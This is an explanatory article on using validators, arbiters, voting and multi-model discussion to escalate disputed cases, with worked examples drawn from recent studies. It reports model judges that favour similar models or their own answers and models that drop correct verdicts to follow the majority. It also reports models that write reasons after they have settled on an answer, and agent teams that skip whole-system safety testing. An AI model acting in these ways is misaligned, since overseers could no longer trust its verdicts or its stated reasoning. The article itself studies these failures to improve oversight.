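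A risk score gives a better order, but the riskiest case is not always the best use of a reviewer's time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) also accounts for how harmful an error would be, how long the review takes and how likely the reviewer is to correct the error. Suppose one verdict has a 60% chance of being wrong, but the message is so vague that a reviewer would correct the error only one time in ten. Another has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer would correct the error eight times in ten. Reviewing the first corrects 0.06 errors on average and reviewing the second corrects 0.24, so the less risky case should come first if the harm and review time are the same. In the paper's tests, the chance of correction was simulated for each case, so a service would have to measure it with its own reviewers.

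## Can another model settle the dispute?

Having a person settle every dispute is expensive, so a service may use another model instead. A validator checks one model's decision before it takes effect. An arbiter chooses between two conflicting decisions. In a discussion, the models read each other's decisions and reasons, and may change their decisions.

### Checking one model's decisions

Suppose a validator checks only the messages that model A flags, and keeps 90% of the correct flags and 20% of the mistaken ones. Model A flags 190 urgent messages and 980 others a day, so 171 urgent messages and 196 false alarms remain. That is better than replacing A with model B, which catches 160 urgent messages with the same number of false alarms. But the validator discards 19 correct flags, which raises misses from 10 to 29. Adding the validator is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 41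 times as bad as a false alarm.

Like any later stage in a chain, the validator never sees the 10 urgent messages that A missed. To recover them, it would have to read the 8,830 messages that A did not flag. If it flagged 90% of the urgent ones and 20% of the others, it would recover 9 urgent messages and add 1,764 false alarms, or 196 for each message recovered. The same validator does much worse here because only about 0.1% of these messages are urgent, compared with 16% of those A flagged.

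If the validator could overturn A in both directions, its verdict would always be final, so the service would catch 180 urgent messages and raise 1,960 false alarms, just as it would using the validator alone. A's verdict matters only if the service limits which decisions the validator can overturn, or requires more certainty to overturn a decision than to confirm it.

A validator may also have less information than the first model had. By default, the judge in NVIDIA's escalation router receives only recent messages, cut to 300 characters each, and NVIDIA warns that the judge may miss a cycle of failures longer than its window. If the judge escalates too often, operators can require two positive verdicts before a conversation moves to the strong model.

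A test of a validator should include correct decisions as well as mistaken ones, since a validator that rejects everything catches every error. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models logic puzzles with proposed solutions to check. Three rejected more than 95% of the wrong solutions when they had to answer in one word, but ten were no better than chance once the researchers included valid solutions. When the models could write out their working, eleven rejected at least 90% of the wrong solutions.

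The researchers then asked the same models to solve the puzzles, but suggested a wrong solution. The models gave that solution as their own answer 93% to 100% of the time, even when they had rejected it as checkers. A service should therefore make the check a separate step and have the software enforce the result, rather than rely on a model to act on it. Longer reasoning may reduce the problem. On physics and biology problems, Gemma 4 31B adopted 45% of wrong suggestions when its reasoning was short and 21% when it was long, although the other models rarely reasoned at greater length when given the space.

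### Checks that need no judgement

Some checks do not depend on a model's opinion. A fixed rule can block automatic replies to any message containing "chest pain". A database look-up can confirm that an order exists before the system closes a complaint about it, and a test can run a program that a model has called correct. Language models' misconceptions do not affect these checks, but the checks cover only what someone thought to specify. The chest pain rule would allow an automatic reply to "my chest feels tight" and block one to "I have no chest pain".

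Many quick checks can prove that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. Kawada and Kellis give the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. The last digit must be 7, because 4 × 8 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 = 7. This check rules out 138 but not 137, which is also wrong.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, tested such a check on a panel of seven models that judged whether each of 600 programs was correct. The check ran each program on a fifth of the available tests, and its result replaced one model's vote. Replacing one vote can change the majority only when the panel is split four to three. On the 98 programs with that split, the check raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points, but the gain could have been due to chance.

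In another trial, the check could overrule any verdict the panel reached after discussion. It changed three verdicts, and only one change was right. Failing a test proves that a program is faulty, so the two wrong changes must have involved faulty programs that passed the partial test. A service can avoid this error by letting a check change verdicts in only one direction. For example, a keyword rule could add flags but never remove them.

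### An arbiter as a third voter

Models A and B disagree on about 1,180 messages a day, of which 46 are urgent. Suppose an arbiter reads only these messages and correctly judges 90% of both the urgent and the non-urgent ones. It would catch 41 of the urgent messages and wrongly flag about 114 others. Including the messages that both models flag, the service would catch 193 urgent messages with 134 false alarms, while model A alone catches 190 with 980 false alarms.

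An arbiter that judges each disputed case for itself gives the same result as a majority vote of three models, because whichever verdict it picks then has two votes. It costs less than a full vote because the third model reads only 12% of the messages. But like a vote, it can still give the wrong verdict when models share errors. If the arbiter always agrees with B, the service pays for three models to get the same verdicts B would give alone.

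*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested an arbiter on disputes among three models from different companies. The models discussed 1,754 test questions and then voted. They split two to one on 686 questions, with the majority right on 511 and the minority on 175. The arbiter, GPT-4o, read the discussions and could overturn the majority. It did so correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, so it was right in 71% of disputes, compared with 74.5% for the majority.

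He and colleagues attribute this failure to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the other models. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the experiment does not show whether a stronger one would have done better.

They had more success with a small statistical classifier that used features of the discussion, such as how often models changed their answers and how much support each side received. It overturned far fewer majorities, making 39 right changes and 9 wrong ones, for a gain of 1.7 percentage points over all the questions. The classifier needed labelled disputes to learn from. The researchers tuned its cut-off separately for each of six tests, using the same questions they scored it on, so the gain is probably too high. With one cut-off for all six tests, the gain was 1.1 points.

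An arbiter choosing among the three models' final answers could not have corrected most of the errors. The majority was wrong on about 451 questions, and on about 276 of those, none of the models ended with the right answer.

### What sways an arbiter

Model judges tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, nine model judges decided, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered exam questions correctly. Qwen 2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

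The pattern also appeared between models from different families. The average correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it judged was 0.84. After adjustment for the models' accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Some of this may be shared error rather than favouritism, because a judge that makes the same mistake as a model will mark the model's wrong answer as right. Either cause would bias an arbiter towards models similar to it.

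A later paper, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), found a similar bias on medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Hiding which model wrote an answer was little help, since revealing the names slightly reduced the bias, by about 8%. A judge may sometimes prefer its own answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier research that used tasks with checkable answers to separate this deserved preference from bias.

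Kawada and Kellis measured how readily a model accepts an error like its own. They had nine models solve arithmetic problems 48 times each without help to find each model's most common wrong answer to each problem. They then suggested that answer to the model and, for comparison, other wrong answers about equally far from the correct one. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own typical error 65% of the time and the other wrong answers 6% of the time. All nine models accepted their own typical errors more often, but the difference was only 6 percentage points for Qwen3 4B, which accepted nearly every suggestion.

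An arbiter is therefore most likely to approve a wrong verdict when it would have made the same mistake itself. The experiment tested this only indirectly, because the models saw a single suggestion rather than two competing verdicts with reasons.

The description of a verdict's source matters too. All nine models accepted a wrong answer more often when the user said a calculator had shown it than when the user only said they believed it, with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points. A prompt that presents A's verdict as "the system's result" and B's as "another opinion" could therefore bias the arbiter towards A.

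Judges also favour answers because of their position, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes as one of the most studied biases. In Kawada and Kellis's tests, the later of two suggestions had more influence. A service can run the arbiter twice, reversing the order of the verdicts the second time, and send the case to a person if the outcome changes. But *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that neither reversing the order nor adding more judges removes a bias that all the judges share.

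### When does a more capable arbiter help?

A stronger arbiter helps if it is more accurate than the existing rule on the disputed cases. Its overall accuracy does not show this, so the service has to label a sample of disputes and compare the arbiter with a simpler rule, such as always following model A or flagging every dispute.

The sample must contain enough urgent cases. In the message example, a random sample of 100 disputes would contain only about four urgent messages, compared with about 320 in a full week of disputes.

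Reading other models' answers can make a capable arbiter less accurate. Kawada and Kellis gave models wrong answers that were close to the truth. These suggestions raised the success rate from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems that models almost never solved alone, but lowered it from 76% to 22% on problems that they usually solved alone. A service with a strong arbiter could record the arbiter's verdict before showing it the other models' reasons, then record its answer again afterwards.

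### Discussion compared with voting

Discussion seems to have an advantage over voting because a model that has noticed a crucial fact can tell the others. The fairest test is whether the group does better after discussion than it would have by voting on its first answers.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with groups of five copies of the same model on seven tests. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a vote on the first answers averaged 76.9% and the best form of discussion averaged 73.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Both methods beat a single copy. Qwen's gap came entirely from an arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and the discussion 76%. On the other six, the vote averaged 73.2% and the discussion 73.4%.

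Choi and colleagues also explain mathematically why discussion might not help. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of *p*, and this belief has the weight of *S* pieces of evidence. The model then reads *n* answers, each with the same probability *p* of being right, and counts each one as another piece of evidence. On average, its new belief in the right answer is

(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

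Individual models may move towards the right answer or away from it during discussion, but their average accuracy stays the same. This result depends on the assumption that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. If right answers were usually more persuasive, discussion would raise accuracy.

The researchers tried to favour right answers by having models keep an answer that matched the majority, or sometimes switch to the majority's answer. With Qwen, this raised the average to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

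*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared discussion with a control in which each model reconsidered its answer alone for the same number of rounds. Each group had three copies of one small model.

| Change after discussion, in percentage points | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
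| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reconsidering alone | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

Llama's gain could have been due to chance. Discussion therefore improved accuracy slightly at best, but it made the groups agree on wrong answers more often. On questions where a group's three copies disagreed at first, they were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reconsidering alone.

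### How often do right answers lose?

In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of Qwen3 4B judged whether answers were correct. When the copies initially disagreed, the others' faulty reasoning swayed the copy with the right verdict in 35% to 40% of cases. Overall accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.0%, partly because cases that began with a correct unanimous verdict stayed correct. A group of this model and two weaker ones scored 84.5%, so the stronger model would have done better alone.

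Shu's panel shows how quickly discussion can remove disagreement as a warning sign. On the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the models were unanimous on 39.5% before discussion and 95.2% after one round, while accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. In a slightly larger sample, 96% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority that the model had seen. One model that had correctly found a bug switched to the majority's verdict, citing that verdict rather than anything in the program.

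Before the discussion, the panel was wrong on 24 programs and divided on 16 of them, so a service that escalated every split would have caught two thirds of the errors. After three rounds of discussion, the panel was wrong on 22 programs and unanimous on all of them, so the same service would have caught none of the errors.

Much of this agreement did not come from persuasion. When Shu asked the models to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, unanimity rose about 80% as much as it did in the discussion. When the models saw random verdicts with empty justifications, about 90% of their changes still followed the majority shown. A service should therefore record the first verdicts, and escalate disputes based on them, before it asks any model to reconsider.

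The programs in these comparisons were easier than average. More than half of the original 600 were left out because at least one model's reply was unreadable, and these were often the programs that most divided the panel. Most of the unreadable replies came from one model, but the pattern was the same when Shu removed that model.

The reasons models give for changing their answers may not explain the change. Batra and colleagues made models answer immediately after reading the other models' messages, before writing any reasoning. Of the answers Qwen changed, 65% had already changed at this point, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. A person who reviews a discussion may therefore be reading arguments that a model wrote after it had settled on its answer.

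### The case for discussion

Discussion is most useful when the models have different information. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave some models false information before they answered. When most of the group was misinformed, discussion beat voting by up to 24 percentage points for two of the models tested. Discussion gave the other members a chance to correct the majority, which would have won a vote. But when only one member was misinformed, discussion was never significantly better than voting, and on ethical questions it was 7 to 12 points worse.

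A routing service could face the first situation if only one model had access to a patient's medical history. It could also give that history to every model and have them vote without seeing each other's verdicts.

Giving the copies different roles may also help. When Choi and colleagues told them to act as a doctor, a psychologist and other experts, discussion scored 84.2% on medical questions and a vote scored 82.4%. On school maths, discussion with assigned roles scored lower than the vote. Similarly, *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that requiring consensus to end a discussion worked 2.8% better than voting on knowledge tasks, while voting worked 13.2% better on reasoning tasks.

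*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) explains that competing arguments can also help an outside judge assess an answer that the judge could not produce or verify alone. The models do not need to agree, so their disagreement remains visible. Shu cites work by Khan and colleagues in which persuasion helped when the debaters were strong. For routing, this supports showing a human reviewer the best argument for each destination. GPT-4o's poor record as an arbiter suggests that it should not replace that reviewer without being tested first.

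### Who is responsible for the whole system?

A team of models can also fail because each member does its own job and nobody checks the result, a problem known as diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Aligning AI Teams* by asking Claude models to build a program that decides whether hospital patients need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders.

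The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No team could meet both goals, because catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. Each team had to choose which goal to meet.

The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and lower by 5 points or less with two other models. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap instead of the largest.

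Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. On average, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference was 4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the behaviours and had access to each program's results, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

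Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap on the sepsis task, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models but was unreliable overall. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program, usually worked much better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

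The study covered only Claude models, and the teams built a triage program instead of routing cases themselves. Its results are still relevant to escalation chains, where each stage can work as specified while the whole chain misses urgent cases. On the sepsis task, neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety nor requiring coders to report concerns to the manager closed the gap. In an escalation chain, the equivalent of a safety lead would be one agent or person who follows urgent test messages from the first filter to the last reviewer and can change the cut-off at any stage.

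## What if competent people would disagree too?

A better arbiter or a safety lead can help a system find the right decision only if one exists. When a case is so ambiguous that competent people would disagree, there is no agreed answer for a vote or validator to find. The best response then depends on why people disagree.

### Three causes and three responses

Suppose a message reads "my father has felt odd since lunch". One nurse would send an ambulance and another would wait, because neither knows the man's age or symptoms. The service should ask about both, or escalate first and ask while help is on the way if the delay could be dangerous.

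It may be unclear whether a rule to escalate any "danger to life" covers a neighbour who drives home drunk every night. Whoever owns the rule can settle that by rewriting it.

If a user describes violent fantasies, two reviewers may have the same facts and understand the rule the same way, yet weigh the user's privacy against other people's safety differently. More facts or clearer wording will not resolve their disagreement, so the organisation has to give someone the authority to decide.

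Some evidence suggests that physicians disagree more when facts are missing than when the medicine is uncertain. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed physicians' judgements of whether chatbot answers met set criteria. The physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases in which the only uncertainty was medical, and on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, so physicians can apparently agree on how to answer a question that medicine has not settled.

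These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and some of the rest may be chance. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked twice at the same borderline breast biopsies and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. So a split between two people doesn't prove that a case is ambiguous.

Rewriting an unclear rule can greatly increase agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three people classified 100 political texts, and their agreement (alpha) was about 0.27. With clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, it rose to 0.64. The three had written both the paper and the new instructions, so they may have shared an understanding that the instructions alone would not give. But several recent models, which had only the instructions, reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with them. Two small, older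 models did worse with the longer instructions.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) looked for unclear rules among 56 principles adapted from those Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the principles, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then borrowed a remedy from law and told every model to interpret the rule by the same method, such as reading it narrowly. This generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed principles, although some methods had little effect on some of them. Greater agreement also doesn't show that the models' shared reading is the one the rule's author wanted.

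### AcuityBench's 217 ambiguous cases

Linzmayer and colleagues measured how far apart the five urgency ratings were for each of the 667 cases that physicians labelled. They squared the number of levels between each pair of physicians' ratings, then averaged the results. A physician could choose two neighbouring levels, which counted as agreeing with either. The researchers classed a case as ambiguous if the average was above 0.75.

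This is a demanding test. If three physicians choose one level and two choose the next, six of the ten pairs differ by one level and the average squared difference is only 0.6. If four choose "see a doctor within weeks" and one chooses "go to the emergency department now", four pairs differ by two levels and the average is 4 × 2² / 10 = 1.6. In each of the 217 ambiguous cases, therefore, at least two physicians were two or more levels apart. In 70 of them, one physician would have kept the patient at home and another would have sent the patient to the emergency department.

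The models' answers varied much less than the physicians' ratings. The researchers pooled up to 15 answers per case from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One level got more than half of the answers in 91.2% of the ambiguous cases, while the physicians' ratings were comparably concentrated in only 8.3%. Some of this gap was to be expected, because repeated answers from one model mostly reflect its randomness, whereas each physician has different experience. But a routing service has only the models' answers, so if it escalated a case only when no level got more than half of them, it would have escalated about 19 of the 217 ambiguous cases.

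The researchers also replaced one physician at a time with a model, which changed the panel's median rating in 32% to 39% of substitutions, depending on the model. That rate is hard to judge without knowing how often a different physician would have changed the median. A model's effect on agreement within the panel was a poor guide to its effect on the median. Adding GPT-4.1 raised agreement (alpha) from 0.04 to 0.13 and adding Llama 3.3 70B left it almost unchanged, yet both changed the median about 36% of the time.

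Finally, GPT-5.4 acted as arbiter. It read each case along with the physicians' ratings, described the source of the uncertainty, and chose a level. Its choice differed from its earlier answer in 70 of the 217 cases. When the physicians had a single most common rating, GPT-5.4 chose a different one 47% of the time.

An emergency physician from outside the panel reviewed 20 of the most divided cases in which GPT-5.4 had changed its answer. The reviewer rated the model's description of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 every time, but agreed with the level it chose in only 10 cases and with the panel's median in 6. In one case, a patient had unequal pupils after a blow to the head. The reviewer and the model both identified whether the difference was new as the crucial question, but the reviewer chose the emergency department and the model chose monitoring at home.

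One reviewer and 20 cases are not much evidence, but they suggest a useful way to divide the work. The model could draft the question that would settle the case, and a person could ask the patient and then decide.

An arbiter can also treat a clear case as uncertain. The researchers took 40 cases on which the physicians had agreed completely and gave GPT-5.4 made-up ratings that were widely split. It still chose the right level for 18 of 20 patients who could stay at home, but for only 14 of 20 emergencies. The test had no comparison without the made-up ratings, so those ratings may not have caused all of the errors.

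### Four expected levels, two observed clusters

Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested whether the way models disagree reveals more than the fact that they do. Their study, *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, was for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Five copies of DeepSeek-V3 decided whether to keep or remove each of 600 social media comments, and explained why. Each copy had instructions to emphasise a different concern: preventing harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law.

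Software measured how similar the explanations were. Wawer and Chudziak expected people to disagree most when the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts, since that would suggest a conflict of values. They expected four distinct levels of human disagreement, one for each combination:

| Explanations | Verdicts | Comments | Human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Different | 85 | 0.81 |
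| Different | Different | 361 | 0.76 |
| Similar | Same | 23 | 0.67 |
| Different | Same | 131 | 0.36 |

The results instead formed two clusters, averaging about 0.77 when the verdicts differed and 0.40 when they matched. The gap between the top two rows could have been due to chance, so the similarity of the copies' reasons added little once the copies disagreed.

In the third row, the copies agreed for similar reasons, yet human disagreement was still 0.67. This is a reason to be cautious about automation, because these cases look like the safest to close without a person. The figure comes from 23 comments, but the researchers' larger follow-up, *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), found 0.59 on 41 comments.

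The copies also disagreed on 74% of the comments, so escalating every split would send most of them to reviewers. Using the four categories to choose what to escalate gave an F1 score of 0.55. F1 combines the share of contested comments that a method catches with the share of its flagged comments that are actually contested. Escalating whenever the explanations differed enough scored 0.50 and caught 92% of the contested comments. If "contested" means the 200 comments with the most human disagreement, escalating everything would also score 0.50.

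### Does disagreement between models indicate disagreement between people?

Disagreement among the models predicts human disagreement moderately well, and more reliably in one direction than the other. In the follow-up, which used GPT-5.4-Nano on 1,000 comments, the correlation between the split in the models' votes and human disagreement was 0.34. Adding the similarity of their reasons raised the correlation to 0.41. The categories lost their advantage when all five copies had the same instructions, so the result depends on how a service builds its panel.

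The 13 models in *Observational Equivalence* did not have different concerns to emphasise. On the tasks with more reliable human coding, two models picked at random disagreed on about 7.5% of the texts on which the human coders were unanimous and on 25% of the texts that split the coders. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases would divide people. At those rates, two models would disagree on 50 of those 200 cases and on 60 of the other 800. A disagreement between the models would therefore raise the chance that a case divides people from 20% to 45%, but the models would agree on 150 of the 200 cases that divide people.

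Training may explain some of this false certainty. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that developers train language models to predict the majority's label, which leaves out the minority. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) predicted disagreement about offensive language from the text alone. Their estimates correlated moderately with the real spread of ratings, but often fell short on texts about which people held opposing views.

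The signal also doesn't show what caused a dispute. In one comment from the hate-speech studies, the writer complains that "these people" are "destroying everything we built". The copies that focus on harm and community norms would remove it, while those that focus on free expression and the law would keep it. Nobody knows who "these people" are, and that missing context might settle the dispute, even though it looks like a conflict of values.

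### Finding faults in written rules

Disagreement can still be useful before a system goes live, when its designers have time to investigate. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used it to find faults in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing as the user asks and giving honest business advice. Twelve leading models of the time answered the requests, and a model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The models' answers differed widely on over 70,000 requests.

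The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. When five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may allow no acceptable answer. All five failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most. Some of these failures came from contradictions in the specification. For example, answering a risky question might break a safety rule, while refusing might break the instruction to assume the user has good intentions.

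The three models that checked compliance also disagreed, with a kappa of 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One checker accepted the answer because everything in it was true, while another rejected it because the omissions made it inaccurate. A clearer specification would state whether an omission can break the accuracy rule.

The method finds only some faults. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay against vaccines, although the researchers argue that the specification allows it. Models can also fail to follow a clear rule, so a person has to read each flagged case before rewriting anything.

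A routing service could run several models on past cases and read the cases where they disagree. *Observational Equivalence* recommends revising the instructions until further clarification no longer resolves disagreements. If the missing facts are also available by then, many of the remaining disagreements are probably about values.

### A third label for contested cases

A service can also let the organisation that uses it decide some cases. Qwen's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes safety filters that label messages as safe, unsafe or "controversial", meaning that the harm depends on context or that different applications would treat the message differently. The organisation can choose a strict mode, which treats controversial messages as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats them as safe. A routing service could instead send controversial cases to a person.

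The choice of mode makes a large difference because test sets follow different policies. On one set of user requests, the largest filter's F1 score was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another set, the scores were 91.4 and 76.0. Qwen reports an average of 90.0 over seven English sets, using the better mode for each. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the best competing filter's 87.0. The third label therefore helps an operator apply a policy, but the operator still has to choose which one.

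The label also reflects human controversy less than its name suggests. Qwen trained strict and lenient models by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples, and marked a message as controversial when the models' verdicts conflicted. This method finds messages near the cut-off between safe and unsafe, but AcuityBench shows that people can be deeply divided on cases that models classify with little uncertainty.

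### One answer or the whole range?

The argument for imposing one answer is that it makes routing predictable. Courts make the law predictable by following earlier rulings, ranking some laws above others and striking down criminal laws too vague to guide behaviour (He et al.). A routing service could likewise keep a file of decided cases and require models and reviewers to follow it. People with similar cases would then get similar treatment, and an auditor could check whether they did. The service also has to send each message somewhere, so it cannot act on three different opinions at once.

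But a single answer can hide the dispute. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that if a test kept every physician's judgement, it could distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. *Observational Equivalence* warns that forcing unclear texts into a category can raise agreement while making the measurement less valid. It proposes reporting a range instead. If reviewers find 150 of 1,000 messages clearly urgent and another 100 ambiguous, the urgent share is between 15% and 25%.

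Some vagueness is also deliberate. He and colleagues note that broad wording lets a law adapt to situations its drafters did not foresee, and makes it easier for people who disagree to pass the law together. They consider vague wording riskier for AI systems, which lack the courts and agencies that constrain how laws are interpreted.

A service can send each case to one place and still record how opinion was divided, and the record is most useful if it includes why people disagreed. If two of five physicians would send a patient to the emergency department because a symptom might be serious, their split is a rough sign of risk, and the service can decide by considering how much harm missing a serious condition would do. A three-to-two split over privacy and public safety doesn't measure a probability, and averaging the two positions may produce a compromise that neither side would accept.

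### Whose judgement counts?

Both approaches depend on whose opinions the service collects. Of AcuityBench's 20 emergency physicians, 17 work in urban departments. Linzmayer and colleagues accept that other specialists might set different thresholds, especially for less urgent cases. A family doctor, for example, might be more willing to wait. Wawer and Chudziak cite research on "jury learning", which lets the designer choose who sits on a simulated jury of annotators. In that research, changing the jury's composition changed a notable share of the verdicts.

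The meaning of a split also depends on what the organisers ask people to do. If they ask for personal opinions, a split shows that opinions differ. If they ask people to apply a rule, a split may mean that the rule is unclear or that someone made a mistake.

Letting the public write the rules is one way to widen the group. In an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 American adults proposed more than 1,100 statements for an AI's principles and cast over 38,000 votes. The organisers kept statements that had enough support across groups with different opinions. In another experiment, people chose rules without knowing how they would be affected, and became more concerned with fairness and protecting the worst-off.

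He et al. argue that such exercises lack the elections, judicial review and public records that hold lawmakers to account. Participants also proposed contradictory principles, so someone still had to choose between them. Someone must also choose between a filter's strict and loose modes. The operator makes that choice, and the people whose messages the filter blocks usually have no say. An organisation that decides such disputes could at least name the person responsible, publish the reasons and let those affected appeal to someone else.
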